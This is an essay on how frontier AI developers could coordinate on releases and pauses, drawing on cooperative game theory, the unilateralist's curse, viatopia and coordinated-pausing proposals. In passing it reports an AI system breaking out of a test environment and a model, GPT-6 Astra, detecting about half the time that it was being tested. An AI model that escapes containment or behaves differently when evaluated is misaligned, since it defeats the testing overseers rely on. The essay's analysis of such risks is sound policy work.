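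Developers who are willing to cooperate also need roughly correct beliefs about each other. If B wants to cooperate but wrongly thinks A is ruthless, B will release, and A's best response is then to release too. A complete account of these beliefs would include what A believes about B's beliefs about A, and so on without end. Regan thinks people can cooperate with much less, as long as they understand the situation, know that the others are well-meaning and understand it too, and have no false beliefs at the higher levels of this sequence.

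The most serious practical objection is that this assumes developers can tell which others are willing to cooperate, which is the hardest part. If A trusts an unwilling B, A holds back alone and the result is 0. If A and B are both willing but each assumes the other isn't, the result is 6. Regan replies that real agents should use a simplified version, estimating how many others of each type are willing instead of examining everyone's beliefs. He adds that any theory that makes the right act depend on what others do will need rules of thumb. This is a fair defence of the theory, but A still has to find out whether B is willing. A shared standard could help if developers apply it where others can see them, because a record of making sacrifices to comply is better evidence of willingness than a statement of good intentions.

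Regan also concedes that working through the procedure can itself do harm. In his extreme example, a mad telepath will bomb a department store if he catches anyone using the procedure. A developer is more likely to lose time, and may miss the chance to coordinate if it spends months studying its rivals' intentions. Regan argues that no theory can avoid every problem of this sort, and that the harm will usually be small compared with the benefits of coordination.

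### Thinking as a team

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden distinguish team reasoning from ordinary game theory by the question each agent asks. In ordinary game theory, an agent asks "what should I do?" and has to predict what the other will do, whereas in team reasoning it asks "what should we do?", finds the best combination of actions for the team and does its part. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes this definition of team reasoning from Bacharach, along with Sugden's view that a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to belong to it. Two companies can therefore reason as a team without a joint board, a voting rule or anything else that would make them a group agent. *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (Petersson 2016) groups Bacharach, Sugden and Regan together because all three trace the standard puzzles of game theory to the assumption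 that only individuals act.

In the Hi-Lo game, A holds back if it reasons as part of a team, because holding back is its part in the combination worth 10. If B has clearly defected, B is no longer on the team, and A should do what is best for the remaining members. If A is the only one left, that again means releasing. The two theorists disagree about what A should do when it is unclear who is on the team.

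Suppose A is a team reasoner, and B is one too with probability w but will otherwise release. If the team's plan is to hold back, the expected result is 10w. If the plan is to release, both companies release whether or not B is on the team, and the result is 6 for certain. Holding back is therefore the better plan only if w is above 0.6. This threshold is higher than the earlier 0.375 because a lone company has to take B's likely conduct as given, while a plan can change the conduct of everyone who follows it. Someone drafting a standard for A and B is choosing a plan. If only half of developers are likely to listen, telling them to hold back gives an expected result of 5, so with these numbers the drafter would do better to tell them to release.

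Critics can say that team reasoning assumes what it should explain. Nothing in the table gives A a reason to think of itself as B's teammate, and if A already expects B to hold back, it can reach the right answer by ordinary reasoning. Defenders can reply that ordinary reasoning gives A no basis for that expectation. A should hold back if B will, and B should hold back if A will, so neither can decide without first knowing what the other will do. If both ask what they should do together, they get the same answer, and each has some reason to expect the other to find it. Bacharach also pointed out that people almost always choose the better option in games like this, which best-response reasoning does not explain. But the players in those games know what each result is worth. Developers may not agree that holding back is worth more than releasing, even if they think as a team.

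### Doing your part when a rival will not

Regan and the team reasoners would have A stop holding back once B is certain to release. Christopher Woodard thinks A still has a reason to hold back, even if the other agents are wholly unwilling to cooperate. He defines a pattern-based reason as a reason for or against an act that derives from the good or bad consequences of a pattern of which the act is only a part (quoted in Lawlor's 2009 review of *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation*). The people involved need not share any goals or intend to cooperate (Woodard 2011).

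Many people seem to reason this way. Someone may think it wrong to have a fourth child because the world would be overcrowded if everyone did, while knowing that their choice will not affect other families' choices. A developer might likewise refuse to train a model in secret because a safe industry would require it to be open, even though its competitors are secretive.

This kind of integrity can be reckless. In the Hi-Lo game, if A holds back while B releases, the world gets 0 instead of 6, and A has made things worse to play its part in a pattern that does not exist. Woodard can reply that he also recognises ordinary reasons based on an act's effects, and that these can outweigh the pattern, so his view doesn't require A to hold back whatever the consequences. It does imply that A has some reason to hold back even if B releases, and that B's defection is a poor excuse for releasing when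 holding back would sacrifice little. But A still needs to know how much weight to give the pattern. *Pattern-Based Reasons and Disaster* (2023) addresses both that question and whether merely hypothetical patterns count at all.

It is also unclear which patterns count. Someone who votes for the better candidate when the worse one wins is, in a sense, part of a pattern of votes with a bad result. A conference discussion with the same title, *Pattern-Based Reasons and Disaster*, considers limiting the relevant patterns to those that the person's act helps to cause, or to those in which everyone's act counts as helping. A stricter option would require the group to act as an agent. Woodard's *Three conceptions of group-based reasons* contrasts this with a view that requires only that the others would in fact play their parts. If a standard adopted either condition, A would have no pattern-based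 reason to hold back alone once B was sure to release.

The economist John Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, gives cooperators ordinary preferences but a cooperative way of pursuing them, which he calls Kantian. According to the summary of *How We Cooperate* (Roemer, 2019), they take the actions they would like others to take. In the Hi-Lo game, A compares both companies holding back with both releasing, and chooses a payoff of 10 over one of 6. A doesn't have to estimate a probability, so two Kantian companies coordinate without trouble.

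This makes Roemer's method simple and also causes its main problem. Since A compares only outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, B's defection makes no difference to the comparison. A holds back and the world gets 0. Roemer has a partial reply, quoted in a hostile blog post, *Roemer's ridiculous Kantian equilibrium* (2019). He thinks solidarity may develop among people who deal with each other all the time, but does not claim that the method is rational in games that people play only once. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, Roemer (2020) admits that he had been ambiguous about whether the method is rational. Frontier developers do meet repeatedly, with every new generation of models, so solidarity is possible. If B shows none, though, A loses this reason for using the method and has to look elsewhere for advice.

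The rule "do what you would want everyone to do" can go wrong even when everybody follows it. In another of Regan's games, the result is 3 if both agents push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. If they must do the same thing, they should both push, which gets them 3, but they would get 4 if only one pushed. Similarly, it may be best for one developer to release a tool for defending against cyberattacks while the others hold theirs back, and the rule would forbid that unless it described each developer's role.

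Regan's approach seems the best starting point for a standard, because it is the only one of these designed to work with any number of defectors. Woodard's reasons are useful to add where a developer gives up little by acting alone, since a developer who accepts them won't treat each lapse by a rival as permission to lapse too.

### When one mistake is enough

So far A and B have known what each outcome is worth. Real developers have to estimate it, and even if they share the same values, some of them will be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what can happen when any one member of a group can act for everybody. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many people could have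 imported rabbits, and only one had to think it was a good idea for the damage to happen.

When any developer can release a model, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and its estimate of the release's value is likely to be too high. The winner's curse in auctions works the same way. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

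Suppose five developers have each discovered the same dangerous technique, and once one publishes it, everyone has it. Publication would do more harm than good, but each developer has an independent 10% chance of thinking otherwise. If each acts on its own judgment, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they publish only when a majority approves, at least three have to make the mistake, and the chance of publication falls to about 0.9%.

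Caution has a cost as well. If publication would be beneficial, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the three obvious rules compare as follows:

| Rule for publishing | Chance that they publish something harmful | Chance that they withhold something beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
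| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every developer a veto doesn't solve the problem, because the most pessimistic one then decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, citing vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The same problem affects any pause that works only if everyone joins. If a pause would be beneficial and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will refuse.

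These figures assume that the developers make mistakes independently, which they may not, because they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and may rely on the same safety tests. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all five would be right or wrong together, and the chance of harmful publication would be 10% under every rule. If they shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 25% when anyone may publish and 5% under majority rule. In this example, correlation reduces both the danger of acting alone and the benefit of voting.

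A shared standard can itself lead developers to make the same mistakes. If every developer must run the same test before release, and the test misses some danger, a vote among five developers adds nothing to the opinion of one. A better standard would specify what developers must find out but let them use different tests or outside assessors. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that majority voting reduces a group's bias only if its members' biases are at least partly independent.

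### When to defer to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who are acting for the common good when any one of them could act, or block action, alone. Each should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's expected bias. This does not always require a vote. Developers can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, though discussion will not resolve some disagreements, and sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous to share.

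A developer that cannot talk to the others can still correct its own estimate of a release's value. It should ask what the release would be worth if every other developer had judged it harmful, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one example, both the true value of an action and the error in each estimate have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four.

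Developers can also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to someone else. They could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though hardly anyone would accept it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975.

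Deferring can be a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives the counterexample of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them. The paper also admits that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission. The first paper replies that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little unilateral action corrected the balance. If past societies were too deferential, the case for conformity is weakest in organisations that already punish dissent, and an employee who discovers that her company is concealing a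 dangerous flaw has more in common with Ellsberg than with Austin.

Deference also makes less sense when a developer disagrees because it has information the others lack. The model assumes that every estimate is equally noisy. A laboratory that has watched its AI system break out of a test environment should show the others what it saw. If it cannot, it should give their votes less weight than its own observation.

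Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the whole project was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers has this problem, because a company that thought frontier models too dangerous to build would not be among the voters. The voters may also share a commercial interest in releasing, whereas the principle is meant for people acting for the common good. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for including everyone affected, and another for excluding any party that will not abide by the result.

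When the group wrongly favours a release, a developer can often decline to take part without breaking the principle. If four of five developers vote to release similar models, the fifth can usually withhold its own without blocking the others. The Hi-Lo game is an exception, because a company that holds back alone reduces the payoff from 6 to 0.

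## Choosing a long-run aim that people with different values can accept

In the examples above, every developer measured outcomes on the same scale. Real developers, governments and citizens disagree about what a good future would contain, so anyone drafting a shared standard has to find an aim that they can all accept but that is still specific enough to guide their decisions.

One choice shows how much the candidate aims differ. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of its rivals and has the staff to do only one of two things properly. It can use the year to build models that discover drugs, which would make treatments available sooner and save a million lives. Or it can hold its models back and put its researchers and computing power into safety work, such as learning to detect when a model is deceiving its testers.

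### What each aim would have the developer do

Utopians imagine a perfect society and then try to build it. A developer whose ideal is a world without disease would prioritize medicine, while one whose ideal is a world where people still govern themselves would probably prioritize safety. Companies that agree only to "build the ideal society" have therefore not yet agreed on what to work on. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill adds that most utopias since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian to later readers, and he expects the same of any designed today.

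Karl Popper took the opposite approach in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he urged reformers to fight the most urgent evils instead of pursuing the greatest ultimate good. He called this piecemeal engineering. People can agree that hunger is bad without agreeing on what an ideal society would be, and they can undo a small reform that goes wrong. A developer who took his advice would probably choose medicine, because patients are dying now and everyone can see whether the drugs work. MacAskill thinks this approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, and that it may encourage people to pursue short-term gains at the expense of the long run. A follower of Popper could answer that a dangerous model is an urgent evil too, and that reformers who value reversible steps should be especially wary of a release that nobody can undo. But they would then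 need a way to weigh a possible disaster against certain deaths, which Popper's rule doesn't provide.

A developer that aimed only to avoid catastrophe would choose safety work however many patients the drugs could save. A developer that also values saving patients could reach the same answer. If the drugs would save a million people, that is 0.0125% of the about eight billion alive today. Safety work would save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than 0.0125 percentage points, even without counting people not yet born. But nobody can measure a change in probability that small, so a developer that prefers medicine can assume a smaller one.

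Avoiding catastrophe also gives no direction once the danger has passed. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts two views. On the "humanity forever" view, a great future must keep recognisably human values. On the other, AI could be a "worthy successor" and great futures will differ radically from the present. People on both sides want to prevent obvious disasters but may disagree profoundly about everything afterwards.

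MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a great deal depends on what happens after humanity survives. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they start from the claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it might be. The estimate depends heavily on how one models value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* considers a model, used in the same series of essays, in which the value of the future is the product of many factors, each between zero and one. With 200 independent factors averaging 0.8, the expected value would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of the maximum, so almost any improvement to the surviving future would matter more than survival itself. But it also rejects the model, because such a product can never be negative and people could easily create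 a future worse than nothing. Whether or not one accepts the model, a standard that measures only survival would count a flourishing world and a miserable one as equal successes.

Differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, is a policy of speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Suppose that AI able to design a deadly pathogen is three years away and a good defence is four years away, leaving people exposed for a year. Bringing only the defence forward by a year would close that gap, while bringing both forward would leave it unchanged. A developer following this policy would judge individual projects rather than choose between medicine and safety as whole fields. It would fund broad vaccines and early detection of outbreaks, and hold back any drug-discovery model that could as easily design a toxin. Sorting projects into the two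 groups is hard because research that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful, and may hasten the systems it was supposed to make safe.

Toby Ord and MacAskill have also promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the best society would be. With this aim, the developer would choose safety, since the reflection can't begin until people are safe. The patients whom the drugs would have saved would then die. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, no longer thinks the period has to be long, because superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) might help people do their reflecting in a short time.

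### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of something more general, which he calls viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to education for a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but can still tell that an education will help.

MacAskill's precise definition is more demanding. He takes the best feasible outcome to be one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, and counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of getting this outcome for certain. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of 90 and a 40% chance of 0 qualifies because its expected value is 54. A society guaranteed to get 45 doesn't qualify, though many people would prefer it. For those who reject expected-value calculations, MacAskill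 offers another definition, which requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The society with a 60% chance of 90 would not meet this definition.

To say what a viatopia would contain, he borrows from John Rawls, who defined primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's societal primary goods are the equivalent for a whole society. His provisional list has five:

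- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds that, to help it correct its course, a society should keep many futures open, help people reflect on their values, arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time, make decisions in ways that help people realise what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

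A commenter on MacAskill's post, Simon, asked when aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions from piecemeal repair, since a piecemeal reformer also wants abundance and low risk. Deciding how to use the year's lead is probably such a case. Waiting a year would delay cures, but a catastrophe could close off every good future, so a developer aiming for viatopia would lean towards safety. It would also have reason to spend some of the year on work outside medicine and safety engineering, such as tools that help rival governments verify a treaty. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, objected that talk of a positive vision distracts from the priority of delaying superintelligence until people can control it. That is a fair worry about emphasis, though someone who wants delay still needs a view about how to use the time.

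### Gaus's case against a shared ideal

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that a diverse society cannot find its way by a shared picture of perfect justice. He restated the argument in his reply to critics in the *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018), using a society that runs four areas of life through markets, bureaucracies or democratic votes. That allows 81 arrangements. Four of them, with illustrative scores for justice as a market socialist might see it, are:

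| | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| A step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| A step away from it | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| The ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Putting public goods to a vote makes the society look more like the ideal but lowers its score, because the market still produces great wealth and the wealthy can dominate the voting. Putting officials in charge of incomes distributes them more fairly but shifts power from voters to experts. The society therefore faces what Gaus calls "The Choice" between a fairly certain improvement nearby and progress towards the ideal.

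The Choice arises because institutions affect one another. A society can get stuck at an arrangement that any small change would make worse, even though a much better one exists. If each institution contributed to justice separately, the society could reach the best arrangement by improving them one at a time. Gaus's model has N features that each interact with K others, and he argues that The Choice becomes almost certain as both numbers grow. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly. Scott Page, another contributor to the symposium, calculates that ten areas of life would allow 59,049.

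The Choice would be easier if people could trust the score of 100, but nobody has lived in the ideal society. Gaus holds that people have reliable knowledge only of arrangements close to their own, and that they will revise their view of the ideal as they approach it. Giving up improvements for the sake of an uncertain ideal can do severe harm. In the Niskanen Center's *How political idealism leads us astray* (2016), Will Wilkinson recalls that revolutionary communists opposed reforms that helped workers, because contented workers might settle for less than the revolution.

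Diversity helps a society search, since people who see a problem differently notice different ways forward. For example, a socialist who counted official control of incomes as a step towards the ideal would not face The Choice in the table. But people who differ that much also cannot agree on the ideal they are searching for. Like-minded people can agree on one, but they see few of the alternatives.

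Blain Neufeld and Lori Watson, who defend Rawls in the symposium, reply that citizens must at least make sure that their separate reforms can work together, and that thinking about an ideal is one way to do this. Gaus answers that compatible institutions can still affect each other badly. But his own example of a manufacturer gives idealists some support. The firm has most of its teams make small improvements to a product but pays a few to try something radical, because small improvements may lead to a dead end.

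### Does viatopia escape the argument?

Viatopia avoids part of this problem because MacAskill does not ask anyone to rank final societies. Some of his conditions also involve familiar problems. People already know a good deal about lowering the risk of a laboratory accident, and a developer can do so without a theory of the perfect society.

Other conditions are much further from being met. No society has arranged its debates so that better arguments reliably win, and nobody knows how such an arrangement would interact with machines that argue better than people do. In a comment on MacAskill's post, David Mathers asked why people would be better at describing viatopia if they are bad at describing utopia. The precise definition makes this problem worse, because applying it requires estimating the value of every future a society might lead to, which is harder than scoring a single ideal.

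The conditions can also conflict, so The Choice arises again. A society that makes its institutions hard to overturn becomes more stable but gives up some options. Rapid growth adds to material abundance but may raise the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill wants a "sufficiently-specified" conception of viatopia to serve as a guide, but the more fully he specifies it, the more it resembles the distant blueprints that Gaus distrusted. If he leaves it unspecified, the developer cannot use it to decide what to do with its year.

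The diversity problem also remains. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and thought that only a breakthrough in how to do philosophy would settle it. Gaus offers a less demanding way to learn from disagreement, in which ideas can pass along a chain of people without anyone deciding which arguments are better. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian may refuse to listen to each other, but the evangelical may talk to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a secular scientist, who talks to the atheist.

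A drafter can still use viatopia as a test for the next step instead of a destination. The developer would ask whether its plan for the year makes later mistakes harder to notice or reverse. It can at least sometimes answer that from what it knows now.

### Who does the steering?

MacAskill wants a society that can "steer itself", but this makes humanity sound like a single agent, which it is not. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) face the same difficulty in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They want to align powerful institutions and AI systems with "the will of humanity", which they define as the set of every person's considered preferences over all possible futures. They acknowledge that turning eight billion people's preferences into a decision requires an aggregation function, a rule for combining them, but they do not say which rule is right.

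The omission matters even in a small case. Suppose that three equal groups rank the uses of the developer's year as follows:

- The first prefers medicine, then an even split, then safety.
- The second prefers an even split, then safety, then medicine.
- The third prefers safety, then medicine, then an even split, which it thinks would waste the year.

Two of the three groups prefer medicine to the split, two prefer the split to safety, and two prefer safety to medicine. Each option loses to another by majority vote, so humanity has no clear collective preference until somebody chooses a procedure for settling on one. As in the three developers' vote on holding a release, whoever chooses the procedure partly steers the outcome.

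A society can correct itself without making decisions as a single agent. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different visions and people may leave any community. Simon suggested markets, with governments taxing harmful side effects and preventing monopoly. Ord replied that even a market without failures can leave one person rich and billions in misery, because economists have shown only that nobody in such a market could gain without someone else losing. Simon agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution.

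In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to miss a great future, and one is that evolutionary forces settle the outcome without humanity ever choosing it. They would therefore not accept just any decentralised process. But deliberate choice doesn't require a single agent. Where mistakes are local and reversible, many communities can choose separately and copy what works. A single agent still has a role in irreversible decisions that bind everyone, and a standard should keep those as few as possible.

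### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People often agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies endorse the same political principles for their own moral reasons. A Catholic may support religious freedom because faith must be free to be genuine, while an atheist may support it because the state should stay out of religion. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it.

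A government that accepts containment rules only because its rivals are equally strong may drop them once it pulls ahead, while one that thinks it wrong to expose strangers to uncontrolled machines still has a reason to keep them. But Rawls was writing about the citizens of a constitutional democracy, who already share a political culture, and developers in California and Hangzhou share much less.

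The legal scholar Cass Sunstein requires less agreement than Rawls does. In 1995 he described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which judges agree on how to decide a case, and on a modest rule to cover it, without agreeing on a general theory. Developers could likewise agree that nobody may deploy a model that has escaped its test environment until they know how it got out, even though one might care about human extinction and another about lawsuits. But because they haven't agreed on the rule's purpose, they may disagree about the first case it doesn't clearly cover.

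Gaus also let people accept a rule for different reasons, which PPE Society's *Jerry Gaus* calls his "convergence" view. He looked for rules that everyone, or nearly everyone, could regard as at least minimally worth following, even if none of them was anyone's favourite. Suppose drug companies would accept a delay of up to six months for safety tests, a health ministry would accept up to four, and safety researchers insist on at least three. All of them could then accept a delay of three or four months. If the researchers insisted on nine, no delay would be acceptable to all of them, and Fred D'Agostino warns in the symposium that this may be normal in a polarised society. Gaus thought the problem lay more in politics than in everyday morality, and noted that Republicans and Democrats still share many rules about violence and property.

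Present agreement may also be a poor guide to later agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that nearly everyone wants health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Once technology has supplied plenty of both, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and they may differ sharply about what that is. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people engaged in moral reflection to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also results from pressure, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign by the American government.

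This is less damaging to viatopia than to an ideal end-state, because societal primary goods only have to serve people until their paths diverge. But it means a standard should include a way to handle that divergence.

### Bargaining between moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future if people's values do not converge. In one of their examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling in return for Annie not littering, and both think the world has improved. In another, people with ordinary moral views get the Milky Way and those who want the most total wellbeing possible get all the other galaxies humanity can reach, so each group gets a future it considers close to the best.

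The developer can divide its year of computing power in the same way. Suppose three months would produce 80% of what the medicine camp wants, and nine months would produce 90% of what the safety camp wants. Splitting the year this way gives the camps 80% and 90% respectively, while tossing a coin for the whole year would give each only 50% on average.

The gain depends on diminishing returns. If every month is worth the same to each camp, the split gives them 25% and 75%, which together are worth no more than the coin toss. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect little from trade between people who always want more resources, unless some project serves both sides. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two people who value the worship of different gods may gain less from bargaining with each other than either would from bargaining with an environmentalist.

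Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can extract concessions from him by threatening to mistreat them. A developer could likewise threaten people who fear disaster by saying it will release a dangerous model unless it gets its way. The people who care most about the outcome would then be the easiest to exploit. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, and that threats are worth preventing even if that requires some sacrifice. A standard that allows moral bargaining should rule out such threats from the start.

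Some people will have no say in choosing the aim. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the right moral view is less likely to be represented when only a few people hold power. They also warn that under majority rule, most people could ban something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority.

### Who rejects the present aims

The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch disputes the terms of the whole discussion. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. They argue that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable turn a policy choice into a fixed constraint, and that expected-value calculations make guesses about unprecedented events look more precise than they are. They also argue that a focus on extinction looks neutral, because everybody opposes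 extinction, but draws attention away from rights and from harms that are harder to count.

The charge of false precision has some force against the 0.0125 percentage points above, and more against a definition of viatopia that rests on the credences of an ideally informed observer. But it doesn't show that safety is the wrong choice, since someone can worry about disaster without multiplying by future generations. AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously. Müller and Spielkamp describe how human rights violations could lead to collapse by eroding democracy until people can no longer coordinate against larger threats. MacAskill lists the ability to coordinate among his primary goods, so the two camps could support many of the same institutions. They would still disagree about the developer's year. AlgorithmWatch would ask why a company should decide, and what the people affected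 want.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) rejects what it calls a "race to replace" people as workers, companions and decision-makers. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. It also opposes any AI development that severely limits humanity's future options, which is close to MacAskill's wish to keep options open. Believers in a worthy successor can also favor open options, but they have different options in mind. The declaration makes human control non-negotiable and denies AI systems legal personhood, which rules out the futures these believers hope for.

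Chinese critics object less to the content of the aims than to who sets them. *China Daily* complained about a framework without China in response to Amodei's September plan for slowing AI. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *2028*, a paper on competition between the United States and China, had argued that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. China could hardly share that aim. Unlike safety, a lead can't be shared, so no bargain gives both countries what they want. The critics include non-Chinese writers too. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, compares the company's policy papers to religious dogma.

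Anthropic has also described a pause that would bind laboratories in several countries under the same conditions. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, recognises that such a pause would need both the United States and China, but discusses it alongside the company's long-term positioning and its "AI safety narrative". The centre's deputy director, Cai Cuihong, argues that recent American administrations all share the premise that China is the main competitor in AI. Whether or not such suspicion is fair, a Chinese developer has reason to ask whether a year of restraint would make everyone safer or only preserve an American lead. A drafter who wants Chinese signatures should therefore leave leadership in AI out of the aim.

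### When opposite policies both comply

The easiest way to satisfy all these critics is to write an aim so broad that nobody could object to it, but developers could then accept it without changing their plans. Suppose a standard asks developers to "advance human flourishing while preserving humanity's options". A company that spends its year on medicine complies, since healthy people flourish and have more options. A company that stops to do safety work also complies, and so does one that races ahead to keep a less scrupulous rival from winning.

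MacAskill's list is open to the same abuse if a drafter adopts it unchanged. The medicine team would cite abundance and scientific knowledge, the safety team would cite catastrophic risk, and the list doesn't rank these aims. He presents it as provisional and illustrative, so the fault would lie more with a standard that copied the list than with his essay.

The declaration is much more specific in places, and even demands an off-switch. But its signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its principles, and companies could interpret the condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence differently. One company could claim broad scientific consensus when 60% of researchers thought the work safe, while another waited for 95%, and both could say they were acting in the declaration's spirit.

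Some vagueness in a standard is useful. Gaus recalls that when he was a boy, the rule against violence towards children allowed parents to smack them. Because people could reasonably disagree about what counted as violence, they came to interpret the rule more and more strictly, until smacking a child in a supermarket clearly broke it. This worked because nobody disputed that the rule forbade some acts. A standard for AI can likewise leave some cases open to interpretation, provided it plainly forbids something a developer might otherwise do.

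A drafter can check whether a proposed aim is too vague before anyone signs it. The drafter gives the text to two teams, one that wants to spend the year on medicine and one that wants to spend it on safety, and asks each to argue that its plan complies. If both succeed easily, the drafter has to add a priority, such as "no gain in speed justifies releasing a model whose escape nobody could reverse". Some parties will then refuse to sign, and the drafter will learn which of them had accepted the earlier text only because it didn't constrain them.

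## Turning the aim into rules each developer can apply

Two developers can agree that no gain in speed justifies releasing a model whose escape nobody could reverse, but disagree about whether a particular model fits that description. To act alike, they need a rule that specifies what triggers it, what a developer must then do, and when the developer may resume. They also need to know the rule's purpose, because many of the proposals made in 2026 would slow AI development without affecting what kind of AI is eventually built.

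### Threshold rules

Under a threshold rule, a developer whose model reaches a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place or stop work until they are. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such rules in their safety frameworks.

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra shows why the condition for resuming after a pause matters. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the company found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, so it evidently did not require a finding of safety before going ahead.

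The trigger can also be loose. Suppose two companies both adopt a rule that applies once a model can break into a well-defended network, and each has a model that succeeds in 2% of attempts. A company that makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success, so it will probably conclude that the rule does not apply. A company that makes a thousand will see about twenty successes. Developers who use different tests are less likely to all miss the same danger, but a rule can still specify how much testing each must do.

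In 2025, OpenAI amended its framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. If every company reserved this right, the least careful company could free all the others to relax their safeguards by releasing such a system.

Threshold rules give AI development some direction, because a company that wants to continue has to pay for safeguards first. They don't affect which capabilities the company pursues, as long as its safeguards keep up with them.

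### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, asked what a company's rivals should do when it finds something dangerous. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but hardly anyone had worked out how. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
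2. Whenever a model fails a set of these evaluations, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would stop training and deploying such models, restrict access to similar ones already on the market, and publish no related research. Participants could not release frontier models for anyone to download, because nobody could recall them. Unlike a general moratorium, which begins on a chosen date, this pause begins with a test result and stops only work that resembles the dangerous model.

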